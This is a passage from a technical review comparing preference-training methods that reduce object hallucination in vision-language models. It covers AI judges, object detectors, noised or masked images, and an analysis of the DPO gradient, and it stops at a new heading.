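Splitting answers into claims makes the judge's task much easier. Yu, Zhang and colleagues had people check the finished pairs, and a pair passed if its chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one. With claim-splitting, 96.7% of the pairs passed, compared with only 66.7% when LLaVA-NeXT gave each whole answer a single grade. Because ties count as a pass, a judge that picked at random would score above 50%, so grading whole answers may have been little better than chance.

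Before training on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated an object in 54.5% of its Object HalBench descriptions. One version of the training with claim-splitting lowered the rate to 20.6%, while overall grades barely lowered it, to 53.1%. Checking the claims with a smaller judge, OmniLMM 12B, gave 90.0% agreement with people and a hallucination rate of 33.0%. A few percentage points of judge error therefore seem to matter a good deal, although three versions are too few to establish how much.

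A judge can improve a model without describing images better than that model does. LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated objects in 12.6% of its own descriptions, while the LLaVA-1.5 model trained on its judgments ended at 10.5%. In another run, OmniLMM 12B judged its own answers, and its hallucination rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. Checking whether an image contains a chair is apparently easier than describing the whole scene without inventing objects. But a model that judges itself will miss a hallucinated object if it makes the same mistake when it checks.

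Peng and colleagues use two detectors to guard against such errors. In their comparison, training on pairs checked by Grounding DINO alone left 14.3% of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucinated object, and YOLO World alone left 12.3%. With both, the rate was 6.6%. (Their main result for the same two detectors is 4.3%, so the comparison probably used less training data.)

Peng and colleagues also tested what to do when the detectors disagree about an object. Ignoring the object gave the 4.3%, treating it as hallucinated gave 8.3%, and treating it as real gave 10.3%. They suggest that treating it as real lets false objects into the description the model then continues. Two detectors can still make the same error. If both overlook a small fork, a sentence that correctly mentions it becomes the rejected one, and the model learns to leave out forks.

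The classifier's accuracy is harder to determine. Yu, Xu and colleagues trained it on 8,400 answers from LLaVA-1.5, labelled by DeepSeek-V3, a language model that cannot see images. DeepSeek-V3 used the COCO object labels and a reference answer from POVID's data to rate each answer from 0 to 6, and answers rated 0 to 2 counted as hallucinated. The classifier agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of held-out answers, but that measures only how well it reproduces DeepSeek-V3's labels, which may be wrong. Some of POVID's reference answers contain hallucinations themselves, and if one mentions a chair that isn't there, DeepSeek-V3 is unlikely to mark LLaVA-1.5 down for mentioning it too.

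Choosing the most extreme of five samples reduces the damage, because borderline answers rarely end up in a pair. Yu, Xu and colleagues add another safeguard in the loss. They compute the margin inside the DPO loss, which is the scaled log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and give each pair the weight

$$w(d)=\frac{\nu^2-1}{(1+\nu e^{d})(1+\nu e^{-d})}+\frac{2}{\nu+1}$$

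Here $d$ is the margin, and $\nu$ is set to 3. The weight is 1 when the margin is zero, about 0.75 when it is 2 or −2, and close to 0.5 when it is large in either direction. A large negative margin means that training has moved the model strongly against the judge's choice, which may mean the label is wrong. The weighting lowered the Object HalBench rate from 13.67% to 12.33%, only four fewer descriptions out of 300.

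For ViPSy, Nam and Jeong repeated the selection with two other judges. Qwen3-VL-30B agreed with Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 98.4% of the choices, and GPT-5 mini did so on 95.8%. Models trained on the three judges' choices performed about equally well, so the choice among these judges hardly matters. However, these figures don't measure how often people would make the same choices, and the two Qwen models may make the same mistakes because they belong to the same family.

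### Shared errors and prompts without a good answer

A preference pair can be poor even when the judge makes no mistakes. RLAIF-V requires only that the two answers differ in their number of false claims, so the chosen answer may still mention a chair that is not in the image. If the rejected answer mentions the chair too, the model gets no clear signal to drop it. Training may even make the model more likely to mention the chair, because it is part of the chosen answer.

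Yu, Xu and colleagues choose an answer only if the classifier labels it free of hallucination. They drop the prompt if all five sampled answers are hallucinated, and also if all five are correct, since the rejected answer would then contain no error.

To test the filter, they trained the same model with and without these prompts, using ordinary DPO without the weights. All figures are for the 7B LLaVA-1.5, and lower is better for every measure except the MMHal-Bench score.

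| Training data | Object HalBench, response level (%) | Object HalBench, object level (%) | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With filtering | 13.67 | 3.45 | 2.86 | 34 |
| Without filtering | 19.00 | 4.82 | 2.14 | 65 |

Leaving in the prompts that the filter removes nearly doubled the amount of training data and made every result worse. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose above the model's 61% before any preference training. The gap on Object HalBench was more modest, at 16 descriptions out of 300. The filter removes both prompts with a hallucinated chosen answer and prompts with a correct rejected answer, so the test can't separate the harm caused by each.

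The MMHal-Bench result also needs some caution because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the classifier's training data on the benchmark's 0-to-6 scale, with the same cut-off for hallucination. The filter may therefore help most with the kind of error that MMHal-Bench penalises.

Filtering removes the images on which the model fails most consistently, so the model can't learn from them. If 90% of the model's answers to a prompt contain a hallucination, all five independent samples will contain one 59% of the time. At 99%, this happens 95% of the time. When LLaVA-1.5 almost always describes a nonexistent chair beside the cat, filtering nearly always drops the photograph from the training data.

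The other methods ease this problem in different ways. RLAIF-V can keep the photograph by allowing a flawed chosen answer. SENTINEL needs only one correct sentence, which is easier to find than a correct description. ViPSy's cue makes a correct answer more likely. Injected pairs don't have the problem, because their chosen answers come from the dataset rather than from the model.

### Training and starting again

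Answers sampled before training become outdated as the model improves. If the model stops calling the cat a dog after the first round, more pairs correcting that mistake teach it little. Yu, Zhang and colleagues therefore run RLAIF-V for four rounds. In each round, the newest version of the model answers 4,000 prompts, LLaVA-NeXT checks the answers, and the researchers use DPO to train the model on the resulting pairs for four epochs.

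Yu, Xu and colleagues train in two rounds, and only the second uses sampled pairs. In the first round, the chosen answer is the ground-truth answer and the rejected one is a hallucinated answer from the model, partly to encourage longer replies. Before they added the weights, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 55.00% to 48.67% in the first round and to 13.67% in the second. Each round uses the model from the end of the previous round as its reference model.

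SENTINEL trains the 7B model on 8,600 pairs in a single pass. Its version of DPO treats the error-free opening of the description as part of the prompt and compares only two alternatives for the next sentence. The shared opening would cancel in the loss anyway, so the gain comes from the short, closely matched pairs. When Peng and colleagues trained on the same number of whole descriptions instead, 10.1% of Object HalBench descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 4.3% for single sentences. However, every sentence in the rejected whole descriptions contained a hallucination, which is rare in the model's ordinary answers.

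The rate also depends on the opening the method continues from. It was 4.3% when that opening was a correct sentence, 8.6% when it was whatever the model would write by default, and 14.3% when it was a hallucinated sentence.

OViP (online vision-language preference learning), a 2025 method, collects its pairs during training instead of between rounds, so they reflect the model's current mistakes. It also uses a diffusion model to create contrasting images from the differences between good and bad answers. For the cat photograph, such an image might show a dog on a table beside a chair, and the model would learn to match each image to its description.

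A model trained with RLAIF-V can also rank its own answers after training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues score each answer by taking the log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to each token, then averaging over the tokens. They use the average because the sum favours short answers. Picking the best of 32 samples this way reduced the 7B model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 10.5% to 6.8%, but it requires generating 32 answers for every question.

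### Cost compared with injection

Creating a POVID-style injected pair takes one paid GPT-4V request, while creating a sampled pair requires generating several answers from the model and checking each one.

For the 7B model, RLAIF-V's four rounds took 48 hours of data collection and 6 hours of training on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. Data collection therefore used 384 processor-hours for 16,000 prompts, or nearly a minute and a half of processor time per prompt. Zhou and colleagues reported between 6 and 20 hours on a single processor for POVID, which has 17,000 examples. The POVID figure excludes the work GPT-4V did on OpenAI's computers, so the true gap is smaller. RLAIF-V has the advantage of needing no proprietary model.

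The sampling methods also differ in how much computation they need. The classifier needs little once trained, since it processes each answer once and outputs a single classification. SENTINEL's detectors are fast, and most of the time goes into generating the candidate sentences. ViPSy is the most elaborate method. Each photograph requires sixteen texts from the model being trained, eight synthetic pictures and ten requests to a 72-billion-parameter judge model, which comes to about 56,000 pictures and 70,000 requests for its 7,000 pairs.

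Injected pairs are also easier to reuse, because they don't depend on what a particular model gets wrong. A developer who wants sampled pairs that match a new model's mistakes has to sample and check again, and one who trains in several rounds has to do this in every round.

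## Errors the model writes itself when its view of the image is blocked

Sampled pairs contain the model's own errors, but a judge has to find them. Injected pairs avoid that step by having another model invent the errors. Several methods try to collect the model's own errors without a judge by having the model under training write the rejected answer while noise or a mask hides most of the photograph. The model has to guess, and the developer labels the guess as rejected without checking it.

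Blocking the image to produce errors follows from the usual explanation of hallucination, that the model relies too much on language habits and too little on the image. If the image is hidden, the model should have only those habits to rely on. But a model that sees the image clearly may make different mistakes from one that sees almost nothing. In that case, the pairs would train the model to avoid errors it makes only when its view is blocked.

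### Noise on the image in POVID's second stage

In the fourth epoch of POVID's training, Zhou and colleagues add random noise to the photograph in small steps, as in the training of diffusion models. After $k$ steps the image is

$$\tilde m=\sqrt{\bar\xi_k}\,m+\sqrt{1-\bar\xi_k}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\bar\xi_k$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $k$ grows. The default is 500 steps. Under the noise schedule that Amirloo and colleagues took from POVID's public code, this gives the photograph a weight of about 0.86 and the noise about 0.50, so a person should still recognise the cat.

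The model doesn't describe the noisy image freely. At each position $i$, it predicts the most probable token after the correct words so far:

$$y_{n,i}=\arg\max_{v}\ \pi_\theta(v\mid x,\tilde m,y_{w,<i})$$

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a knife and a plate. Given the text "In the image, there are knife and", the model's top prediction for the next word is "plate" with the clean image and "fork" with 500 steps of noise added. With 999 steps it is "pixel", because the model has started to describe the noise.

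For the cat photograph, noise might change "table" to "couch" and "bowl" to "chair". The model still predicts the word after "couch" from the correct words "a grey cat on a table", so the rejected answer becomes "a grey cat on a couch beside a chair". This keeps most of the correct answer, and the errors fall on the words that depend most on the image. The model makes these predictions during training, so they change as it improves.

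Predicting one token at a time can also produce nonsense. In an example from Amirloo and colleagues, the correct answer calls Big Ben "a famous attraction", and the noisy version calls it "a famous landraction". The model apparently started to write "landmark", but then received the correct start of "attraction" and finished that word instead. Whole phrases can also stop making sense. If the correct answer ended with "a bowl of milk", replacing only "bowl" with "chair" would give "a chair of milk". Amirloo and colleagues argue that the model already gives such text a low probability, so it learns little from DPO on these pairs.

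POVID then combines two rejected answers, the one with GPT-4V's injected errors ($y_t$) and the one from the noisy image ($y_n$), in a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta_0\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m)}-\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,m)}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x,\tilde m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_n\mid x,\tilde m)}\right)\right]$$

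The three $\beta$ coefficients weight the answers. According to Amirloo and colleagues, the public code does something else, and averages two ordinary DPO losses:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_t)+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_n)$$

These formulas can train the model quite differently. Suppose training has brought the weighted log-ratio of GPT-4V's answer down to −4, while those of the other two answers are still at 0. In the paper's loss, $\sigma$ is then 0.98, and the gradient that makes the noisy-image answer less likely is proportional to $1-0.98$, or about 0.02. In the averaged version, that answer has its own $\sigma$, which is still 0.5, and the corresponding factor is 0.25. The paper's loss therefore nearly stops correcting the model's own errors once the model has learned to avoid GPT-4V's.

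The formulas also differ in the image they use to score $y_n$. The paper uses the noisy image, so the loss directly lowers the probability of "chair" only when the photograph is noisy. The averaged version, as Amirloo and colleagues write it, uses the original photograph for both losses. It is unclear which version produced the published scores.

In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, training LLaVA-1.5 only on noisy-image answers reduced the share of its captions containing a hallucinated object from 66.8% to 50.4%. Training only on injected pairs reduced it to 39.6%. Using both worked better than either alone, but the noise stage also added an epoch of training, which may explain part of the gain.

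Amirloo and colleagues had less success with LLaVA-1.6, a stronger model. They scored it on MMHal-Bench using GPT-4o as the judge, which received the image as well as the reference answer. After training on 5,000 of POVID's GPT-4V pairs, the model scored 2.93 out of 6. When they added POVID-style noise, the score fell to 2.64, below the untrained model's 2.75. They suspect that the nonsensical answers caused the drop.

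Zhou and colleagues offer the knife example as evidence that noise brings out the model's usual errors. "Fork" is a typical hallucination, but they don't compare the errors the model makes on noisy images with those it makes on clean photographs.

### Bias-driven hallucination sampling

Amirloo and colleagues designed bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS) to avoid the nonsense and the remarks about pixels that POVID's noise causes. BDHS uses a random mask to stop the language model from attending to most of the image tokens, rather than adding noise to the picture. For each token, it draws a number between 0 and 1 and leaves the token visible only if the number is at least 0.99, so on average the model can use one image token in a hundred.

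The rest of the method keeps the rejected answer readable and close to the correct one:

1. Split the correct answer into sentences and pick a random cutting point in each.
2. Keep the words before the cut and have the model, with its masked view, finish the sentence.
3. Return to the correct answer for the next sentence, so that each completion follows correct text only.
4. Compare the finished answer with the correct one using a small sentence-embedding model, which turns text into vectors. If their cosine similarity is above 0.97, start again with a new mask and new cuts.
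5. If four attempts fail, have the model write a whole answer with a masked view and no help from the correct one, and accept the result.

If a correct sentence starts with "yes" or "no", the method swaps the word half the time, because a short answer after "Yes," is often easy to complete correctly without the image.

Suppose the correct answer is "A grey cat sits on a table. The bowl beside it is empty." Cutting after "on a" and after "beside it is" could give "A grey cat sits on a couch. The bowl beside it is full of milk." The model finishes each sentence in its own words, so it can't produce a spliced phrase like "a chair of milk". It again completes the second sentence with the correct first sentence as context, so the couch does not lead it to add cushions and a living room.

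The first attempt gave a sufficiently different answer for over 74% of the 5,000 POVID examples, and four attempts raised this to over 90%. Even when Amirloo and colleagues masked every image token and let the model write freely, 7% of the answers were still too similar to the correct ones. They suggest the model could guess these answers or remembered them from training, since LLaVA-1.6 had already seen the same dialogues.

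The similarity check detects changes in meaning, whether or not they are errors. "A grey cat sits on a table and looks at the camera" differs from the correct sentence but may be true, and BDHS would still use it as the rejected response. A wrong relation, such as "under a table", may change the embedding very little, so the check could discard a useful error.

An example from Amirloo and colleagues lets us compare errors made with and without the image. They asked the model for the names on a street sign, and in both cases it continued from the start of the correct answer.

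| The model's view | Names in the answer |
|---|---|
| (Correct answer) | Telegraph Hill, Greenwich Road |
| Full | Greenwich, Telephone Hill |
| About 2% of image tokens | Telephone Pole, Newspaper Box |
| About 1% of image tokens | Broadway, Spring Street |
| No image tokens | Main Street, Elm Street |

The model misreads one word and drops another when it has a full view, but with 1% of the image tokens it writes street names that would suit almost any American city. Training it to avoid "Broadway" probably does little to stop it reading "Telegraph" as "Telephone". This is only one example, and reading text depends on fine detail more than recognising a table does, but Amirloo and colleagues do not compare masked-view and full-view errors more broadly.

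When BDHS used noisy images instead of masks, the model's answer for the same sign was that the image was very blurry. Across the 5,000 examples, over 99% of the noisy-image answers passed the similarity check, mostly because they were about the poor image quality. Such an answer is honest about what the model can see, so using it as the rejected answer could discourage the model from admitting uncertainty.

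Masking also gave better results after training than adding noise to the image. On MMHal-Bench with GPT-4o as judge, the model scored 2.48 after training on noisy-image answers and 2.71 after training on masked-view ones. Masking without the returns to the correct answer scored 2.51. All three scores were below the untrained model's 2.75 and the 2.93 from training on GPT-4V's injected errors. With every image token masked, BDHS scored 2.80, slightly above the untrained model. It scored 2.99 with about 1% of the tokens visible and the model writing new rejected answers throughout training.

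Other measures improved when the masked-view answers were prepared in advance. Coverage of the labelled objects rose from 68.1% to 75.6%, and the POPE score rose from 86.4 to 88.8. The higher coverage means the model described more of each scene, which also gave it more chances to make mistakes.

### APASI's blind rewriting

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present APASI (Autonomous Preference Alignment via Self-Injection) in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*. The method removes the image completely but steers the model towards errors it is known to make.

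The chosen answer is the model's own description of the photograph, including any hallucinations. To make the rejected answer, the method replaces about a fifth of the sentences, usually one per description. It never picks the first sentence, and it favours later ones because hallucinations tend to appear late in a description. In a five-sentence description, it is one and a half times as likely to pick the last sentence as the second.

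The method then looks for an object that the model often mentions alongside those in the description, based on counts across all the model's descriptions. It puts this object into a stock opening such as "There is a chair", and the model finishes the sentence from the question and the preceding text, without the image.

For the cat photograph, the chosen answer could be "A grey cat sits on a table. It looks relaxed. There is a bowl beside it." If the method replaces the second sentence, the rejected answer might be "A grey cat sits on a table. There is a chair nearby, perhaps for its owner. There is a bowl beside it."

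As in some RLAIF-V pairs, both answers in an APASI pair may share a hallucination. APASI requires only that the new object be absent from the description, so the object may still be in the photograph. If the model had left out the bowl, APASI could add "There is a bowl" as an error and train the model to ignore a real object. Lu and colleagues don't report coverage, so it is hard to tell how often this matters.

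Training on 23,000 pairs lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with a hallucinated object from 51.0% to 38.1%. Three rounds of training reduced it to 31.7%, with the share of replaced sentences falling from 60% to 40% and then 20%. A single round with 130,000 pairs reduced it to 23.2%, close to the 20.8% listed for RLAIF-V, which needs an outside judge. On AMBER, the larger dataset lowered CHAIR from 7.8% to 3.5%. For Qwen2-VL, a newer model, the smaller dataset lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 44.4% to 23.8%. POPE scores improved only when the model described the image before answering.

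Lu and colleagues also changed how they made the errors, using the same images and base model each time.

| Source of the errors | Descriptions with a hallucinated object (%) |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.0 |
| APASI | 38.1 |
| Any sentence equally likely to be replaced | 39.7 |
| Random absent object instead of an associated one | 44.4 |
| Object names replaced within the original sentences | 49.6 |
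| No object supplied to the model | 66.7 |

The last result raises a concern about all methods that rely on a blocked view. Without an object to write about, the model often produced a harmless or true sentence. For a photograph of a man holding a kite, it wrote that the kite was flying high in the sky, which Lu and colleagues say was correct. Training on such pairs increased hallucination. BDHS also supplies no false object, but it uses a similarity check and leaves a small part of the image visible, so the two methods are hard to compare.

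Replacing object names failed for the opposite reason. It produced phrases such as a man "holding a car with long streamers", which the model was unlikely to write anyway. Replacing names with associated objects worked better than using random ones, which supports the idea that the errors should resemble the model's own.

Adding POVID's 17,000 GPT-4V pairs lowered the rate further, from 38.1% to 34.9%. The model may learn something from GPT-4V's errors that it doesn't learn from APASI's, but the extra data could also explain the drop. With only 6,000 of APASI's own pairs, the rate was 46.0%.

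APASI has better evidence than POVID or BDHS that its errors match those the model makes when it can see the full image. Of the objects LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in ordinary descriptions, 67.9% were among the five that most often appear with an object actually in the image. Removing the fifth sentence from each description lowered the hallucination rate from 51.0% to 37.0%, while removing the first lowered it only to 49.8%. APASI therefore picks plausible objects and places them where errors are common. But these figures are averages over many images, and even if the model often hallucinates chairs beside tables, it may not add one to a particular photograph.

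Lu and colleagues argue that corrupting the image, as POVID does, fails to reproduce real hallucination patterns. Their ablations don't include noisy or masked images, so they haven't tested this directly.

### Degraded images and stripped reasoning in 2026

*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes two pairs from each photograph. For the first, it uses the model's attention to find the region most relevant to the question. The model writes the rejected answer from a copy of the photograph with that region partly erased, and the chosen answer from the original photograph plus an enlarged crop of the region. If the region contains a bowl, the rejected answer might be "a grey cat on a table beside a cup" and the chosen answer "a grey cat on a table beside a bowl".

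For the second pair, the rejected answer is the model's full answer to a noisy image. The model generates the chosen answer from the clean image, using a decoding rule that favours words whose scores drop when noise is added. A filter then removes pairs with unnatural text and pairs in which the reference model assigns a much higher probability to one answer than to the other. This filter should remove some errors that the model would never make from the clean image.

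Zhang and colleagues also want the model to handle poor-quality images, so the training loss for the second pair uses the noisy image for both answers. Errors made under noise are the right ones to correct for that purpose. On POPE images with moderate noise, the trained model's F1 score was more than 4 points higher than the untrained model's.

On ordinary images, the share of LLaVA-1.5's AMBER descriptions with a hallucination also fell, from 36.4% to 26.7%. DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections lowered it only to 34.5%. The paper's ablation table gives 29.3%, not 26.7%, for what seems to be the same model. Removing either kind of pair raised the rate to about 34%. The drop was much smaller for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 39.1% to 38.2%.

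Zhang and colleagues also scored how well each kind of pair fits the base model, where a negative score means the pair should be hard to learn from. RLHF-V's pairs averaged −58.5, the pairs made with an erased image region averaged 12.4, and those made with noise averaged 45.6. But each score is for a whole pair, so it can't show that the model would make the rejected errors when it sees the image clearly.

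*Reasoning Matters* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RC-DPO (reasoning-conditioned DPO) for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The model sees the full image while it writes, and the method then deletes the 20% of reasoning tokens that attended most to the image. For example, "The grey cat is on the table beside the bowl, so it could knock the bowl over" might become "The is on the beside the bowl, so it could knock the over".

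The better reasoning chain comes from a search over many alternatives, scored by a verifier. RC-DPO adds a second loss to ordinary DPO, which compares how strongly the two chains support the same correct answer $a_w$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RC}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,m,c_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid x,m,c_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,m,c_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid x,m,c_l)}\right)$$

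Here $c_w$ is the good chain and $c_l$ is the stripped one. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes more likely after the good chain than after the stripped one, relative to the reference model. Kong and colleagues chose this target because a model they had trained with ordinary DPO gave answers with no hallucinated objects when its reasoning contained none.

The model would not normally produce the stripped chain, which has missing words where a hallucination would have false ones. Kong and colleagues don't compare the two kinds of error. The difference matters less for $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RC}}$, which uses the chain only as context and doesn't lower its probability. The ordinary DPO loss does lower the chain's probability, but this probably teaches the model little because it would rarely write such broken text.

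RC-DPO still reduced hallucination in all four reasoning models that Kong and colleagues tested. On Object HalBench, the share of R1-Onevision's descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 36.7% to 21.7%, whereas with RLAIF-V training it was 38.0%. In their ablation, removing $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RC}}$ hurt results more than removing either the search for good chains or token deletion.

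## What direct preference optimization learns from each kind of pair

Many of these methods use the standard DPO loss and differ mainly in where the two answers come from. The gradient of that loss gives the direction and size of each update, so it helps explain what a model can learn from an injected, sampled or corrected pair. It also separates two questions that discussions of on-policy data often merge, namely whether the chosen answer is likely under the reference model and whether the rejected answer is.

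### The gradient

For a single pair, let $d$ again be the margin inside the loss, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected answer. The loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, and its derivative with respect to $d$ is $-\sigma(-d)$. The reference model never changes, so only the two $\log\pi_\theta$ terms depend on the parameters $\theta$. The chain rule then gives

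$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-d)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,m)\right]$$

Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, both with the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-d)$. Before the first update, $\sigma(-d)$ is 0.5 for every pair. When the margin $d$ reaches 3, it falls to about 0.05, and the pair has nearly stopped contributing.

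The weight depends on how far the two probabilities have moved since training began, not on how likely the answers are. If a chosen answer rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the margin grows as much as if it had risen from one in a thousand to near certainty. But the model will still almost never write the one-in-a-million answer. The margin can also grow while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

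| Pair | Is the chosen answer likely under the reference model? | Is the rejected answer likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | Often, if the model learned it in supervised fine-tuning | Often not, because another model wrote the error |
| Sampled | Yes | Yes |
| Corrected | Not always, because an editor supplied some of the words | Yes |

### Chosen answers that the model rarely gives

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO cannot teach a model an answer that the reference model practically never gives. Their argument starts from the KL-divergence in the objective behind DPO:

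$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

If the trained model gives an answer a fixed positive probability while the reference model's probability for that answer approaches zero, the fraction in the answer's term grows without limit, and so does the divergence. They conclude that no model trained on this objective can learn such an answer.

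This is correct in the limit, but real models compute their probabilities with a softmax, which never outputs exactly zero. Suppose an answer has a reference log-probability of −60, which is what 60 tokens with a typical probability of 0.37 would give. To put a probability of 0.5 on this answer, the trained model needs a divergence of at least

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{e^{-60}}+0.5\log 0.5\approx 29\ \text{nats}$$

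(A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural.) With $\beta=0.1$, the value that Yang and colleagues use, the penalty is 2.9 units of reward, which is large but finite. The same calculation for the earlier 60-token answer, with a probability of 0.8 for every token, gives about 6 nats. So the two penalties differ by a factor of five, and there is no sharp line between learnable and unlearnable answers.

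A reward advantage of 6 over the alternatives would be enough to make the model give the unlikely answer half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that advantage means a rater prefers the answer 99.75% of the time. That rate is plausible when the rejected answer mentions a dog and the photograph shows a cat instead.

Yu, Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the closed form of the best model, which multiplies each reference probability by a weight that depends on the reward. They argue that because this weight is bounded, an answer with a reference probability near zero stays near zero. But the weight is $\exp(r/\beta)$, which is already $e^{60}$ for a reward of 6 with $\beta=0.1$, so the bound still allows very large increases in probability.

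Yang and colleagues make a better argument from the gradient. Suppose training raises the log-probability of an unlikely chosen answer from −60 to −30 and leaves that of the rejected answer unchanged. The margin is then 3, and the weight on the pair has dropped to about a tenth of its starting value, although the chosen answer still has a probability of only about one in ten trillion. A chosen answer that starts at −13 can gain at most 13 nats, which gives a margin of 1.3, so the weight would still be over 40% of its starting value even when the model was almost certain to write that answer. The loss therefore levels off too early for unlikely answers. Yang and colleagues say this happens after a single update, which seems too fast for the small learning rates in use, but they are right about the direction of the effect.

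### How far the trained models moved

To get around the problem, Yang and colleagues make the chosen answers likely before DPO begins. In their method, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), the model answers a prompt, and GPT-4V rewrites the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible. They then use supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the rewritten answers and the ground-truth answers. The fine-tuned model becomes the reference model for DPO, and the model's original answers are the rejected ones.

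They measured the divergence between versions of LLaVA-1.5 at each token of 200 heavily revised answers and averaged the results. "Alignment" in the table means the supervised step.

| Models compared | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, from the base model | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Alignment only, from the base model | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| Alignment plus DPO, from the base model | 0.371 | 0.261 |
| Alignment plus DPO, from the aligned model | 0.025 | 0.036 |

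Alignment followed by DPO moved the 7B model almost ten times as far from its starting point as plain DPO did, at 0.371 nats per token compared with 0.039. Over a 60-token answer, these would add up to about 22 nats and 2 nats. Yang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the KL constraint limits plain DPO.

The rest of the table makes that reading less secure. Most of the distance comes from the supervised step, which alone moved the 7B model by 0.276. DPO moved the aligned model by only 0.025, less than it moved the base model, even though alignment had made the chosen answers more likely. If unlikely answers were the main obstacle, we might expect DPO to move the aligned model more. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap between the supervised step and DPO is that Yang and colleagues started supervised fine-tuning at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and DPO at $10^{-6}$,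 a twentieth of that.

They also plotted the average log-probability per token of the 200 revised answers. It barely changed after plain DPO but rose clearly with alignment. This fits their account, but small shifts per token can add up in a long answer. In a 100-token answer, a gain of 0.3 nats per token is enough for the margin to reach 3 at $\beta=0.1$.

Plain DPO also helped somewhat on these data. On LLaVA-OneVision 7B, a newer model, it lowered the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucinated object from 44.7% to 34.7%, though the full method lowered it to 15.3%. The rejected answers came from the model itself, so DPO could make the model's own errors less likely even if the model learned little from the corrections.

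### One word after "a grey"

Yang and colleagues criticise injected pairs for a different reason. If supervised fine-tuning already included the ground-truth answers, the model already gives the chosen responses a high enough probability. The problem is that the rejected responses contain errors the model did not generate. They argue that training on these pairs raises the probability of the correct answer but does not identify the model's own hallucinations or make them much less likely.

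An example with invented numbers shows how far this holds. Suppose the model is describing the photograph of the cat and has written "a grey". Its next word is "dog" with probability 0.55, "cat" with 0.40 or "rabbit" with 0.05. "Dog" is the model's own error, while "rabbit" comes from a stronger model that was asked for a false answer.

A model computes these probabilities from one score per word, called a logit. Raising the log-probability of "cat" raises its logit and lowers every logit in proportion to the word's current probability. Lowering the log-probability of the rejected word does the reverse. Since both answers begin with "a grey", the proportional parts cancel, which leaves an increase in the chosen word's logit and an equal decrease in the rejected word's. With a step of 0.2, the probabilities become:

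| | dog | cat | rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Injected pair: "cat" over "rabbit" | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Sampled pair: "cat" over "dog" | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

The injected pair makes "dog" less likely, because "cat" gains probability and the probabilities must sum to one. But it raises the logit of "cat" relative to that of "dog" only half as fast as the sampled pair does. With the sampled pair, the logit of "cat" rises by 0.2 and that of "dog" falls by 0.2. With the injected pair, the logit of "cat" rises by the same amount, but that of "dog" doesn't change. After one update, "cat" would be the most probable word for the model trained on the sampled pair, while the other model would need a second update of the same size.

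Half the speed is a modest handicap that a developer could offset with more pairs. A larger weakness is that the answers in an injected pair may not differ where the model makes mistakes. Suppose the model names the cat correctly but tends to add "and a chair" at the end. The injected pair is "a grey cat on a table beside a bowl" against "a grey cat under a table beside a bowl". DPO strongly raises the probability of "on" and lowers that of "under". Both answers stop after "bowl", so DPO raises the probability of stopping in one context and lowers it in a nearly identical one. These effects largely cancel, and the model keeps adding a chair. A sampled pair in which only the rejected answer continues with "and a chair" trains the model at the exact point where it should stop.

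The gradient does not depend on who wrote the rejected answer, so if GPT-4V happens to inject "dog", the update is the same as for the sampled pair. The difference between injected and sampled pairs therefore depends on how often the injected errors match the model's own. HALVA's training curves suggest that many of its substitutions were at least credible alternatives to the correct phrase.

In the illustration, each logit can change independently. In a real model, the logits all depend on shared weights, so an update on this photograph also changes the model's answers about other photographs. A model that learns to prefer "cat" to "rabbit" here may get better at recognising animals generally, or it may only learn to avoid answering "rabbit".

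### Does the main hallucination always stay on top?

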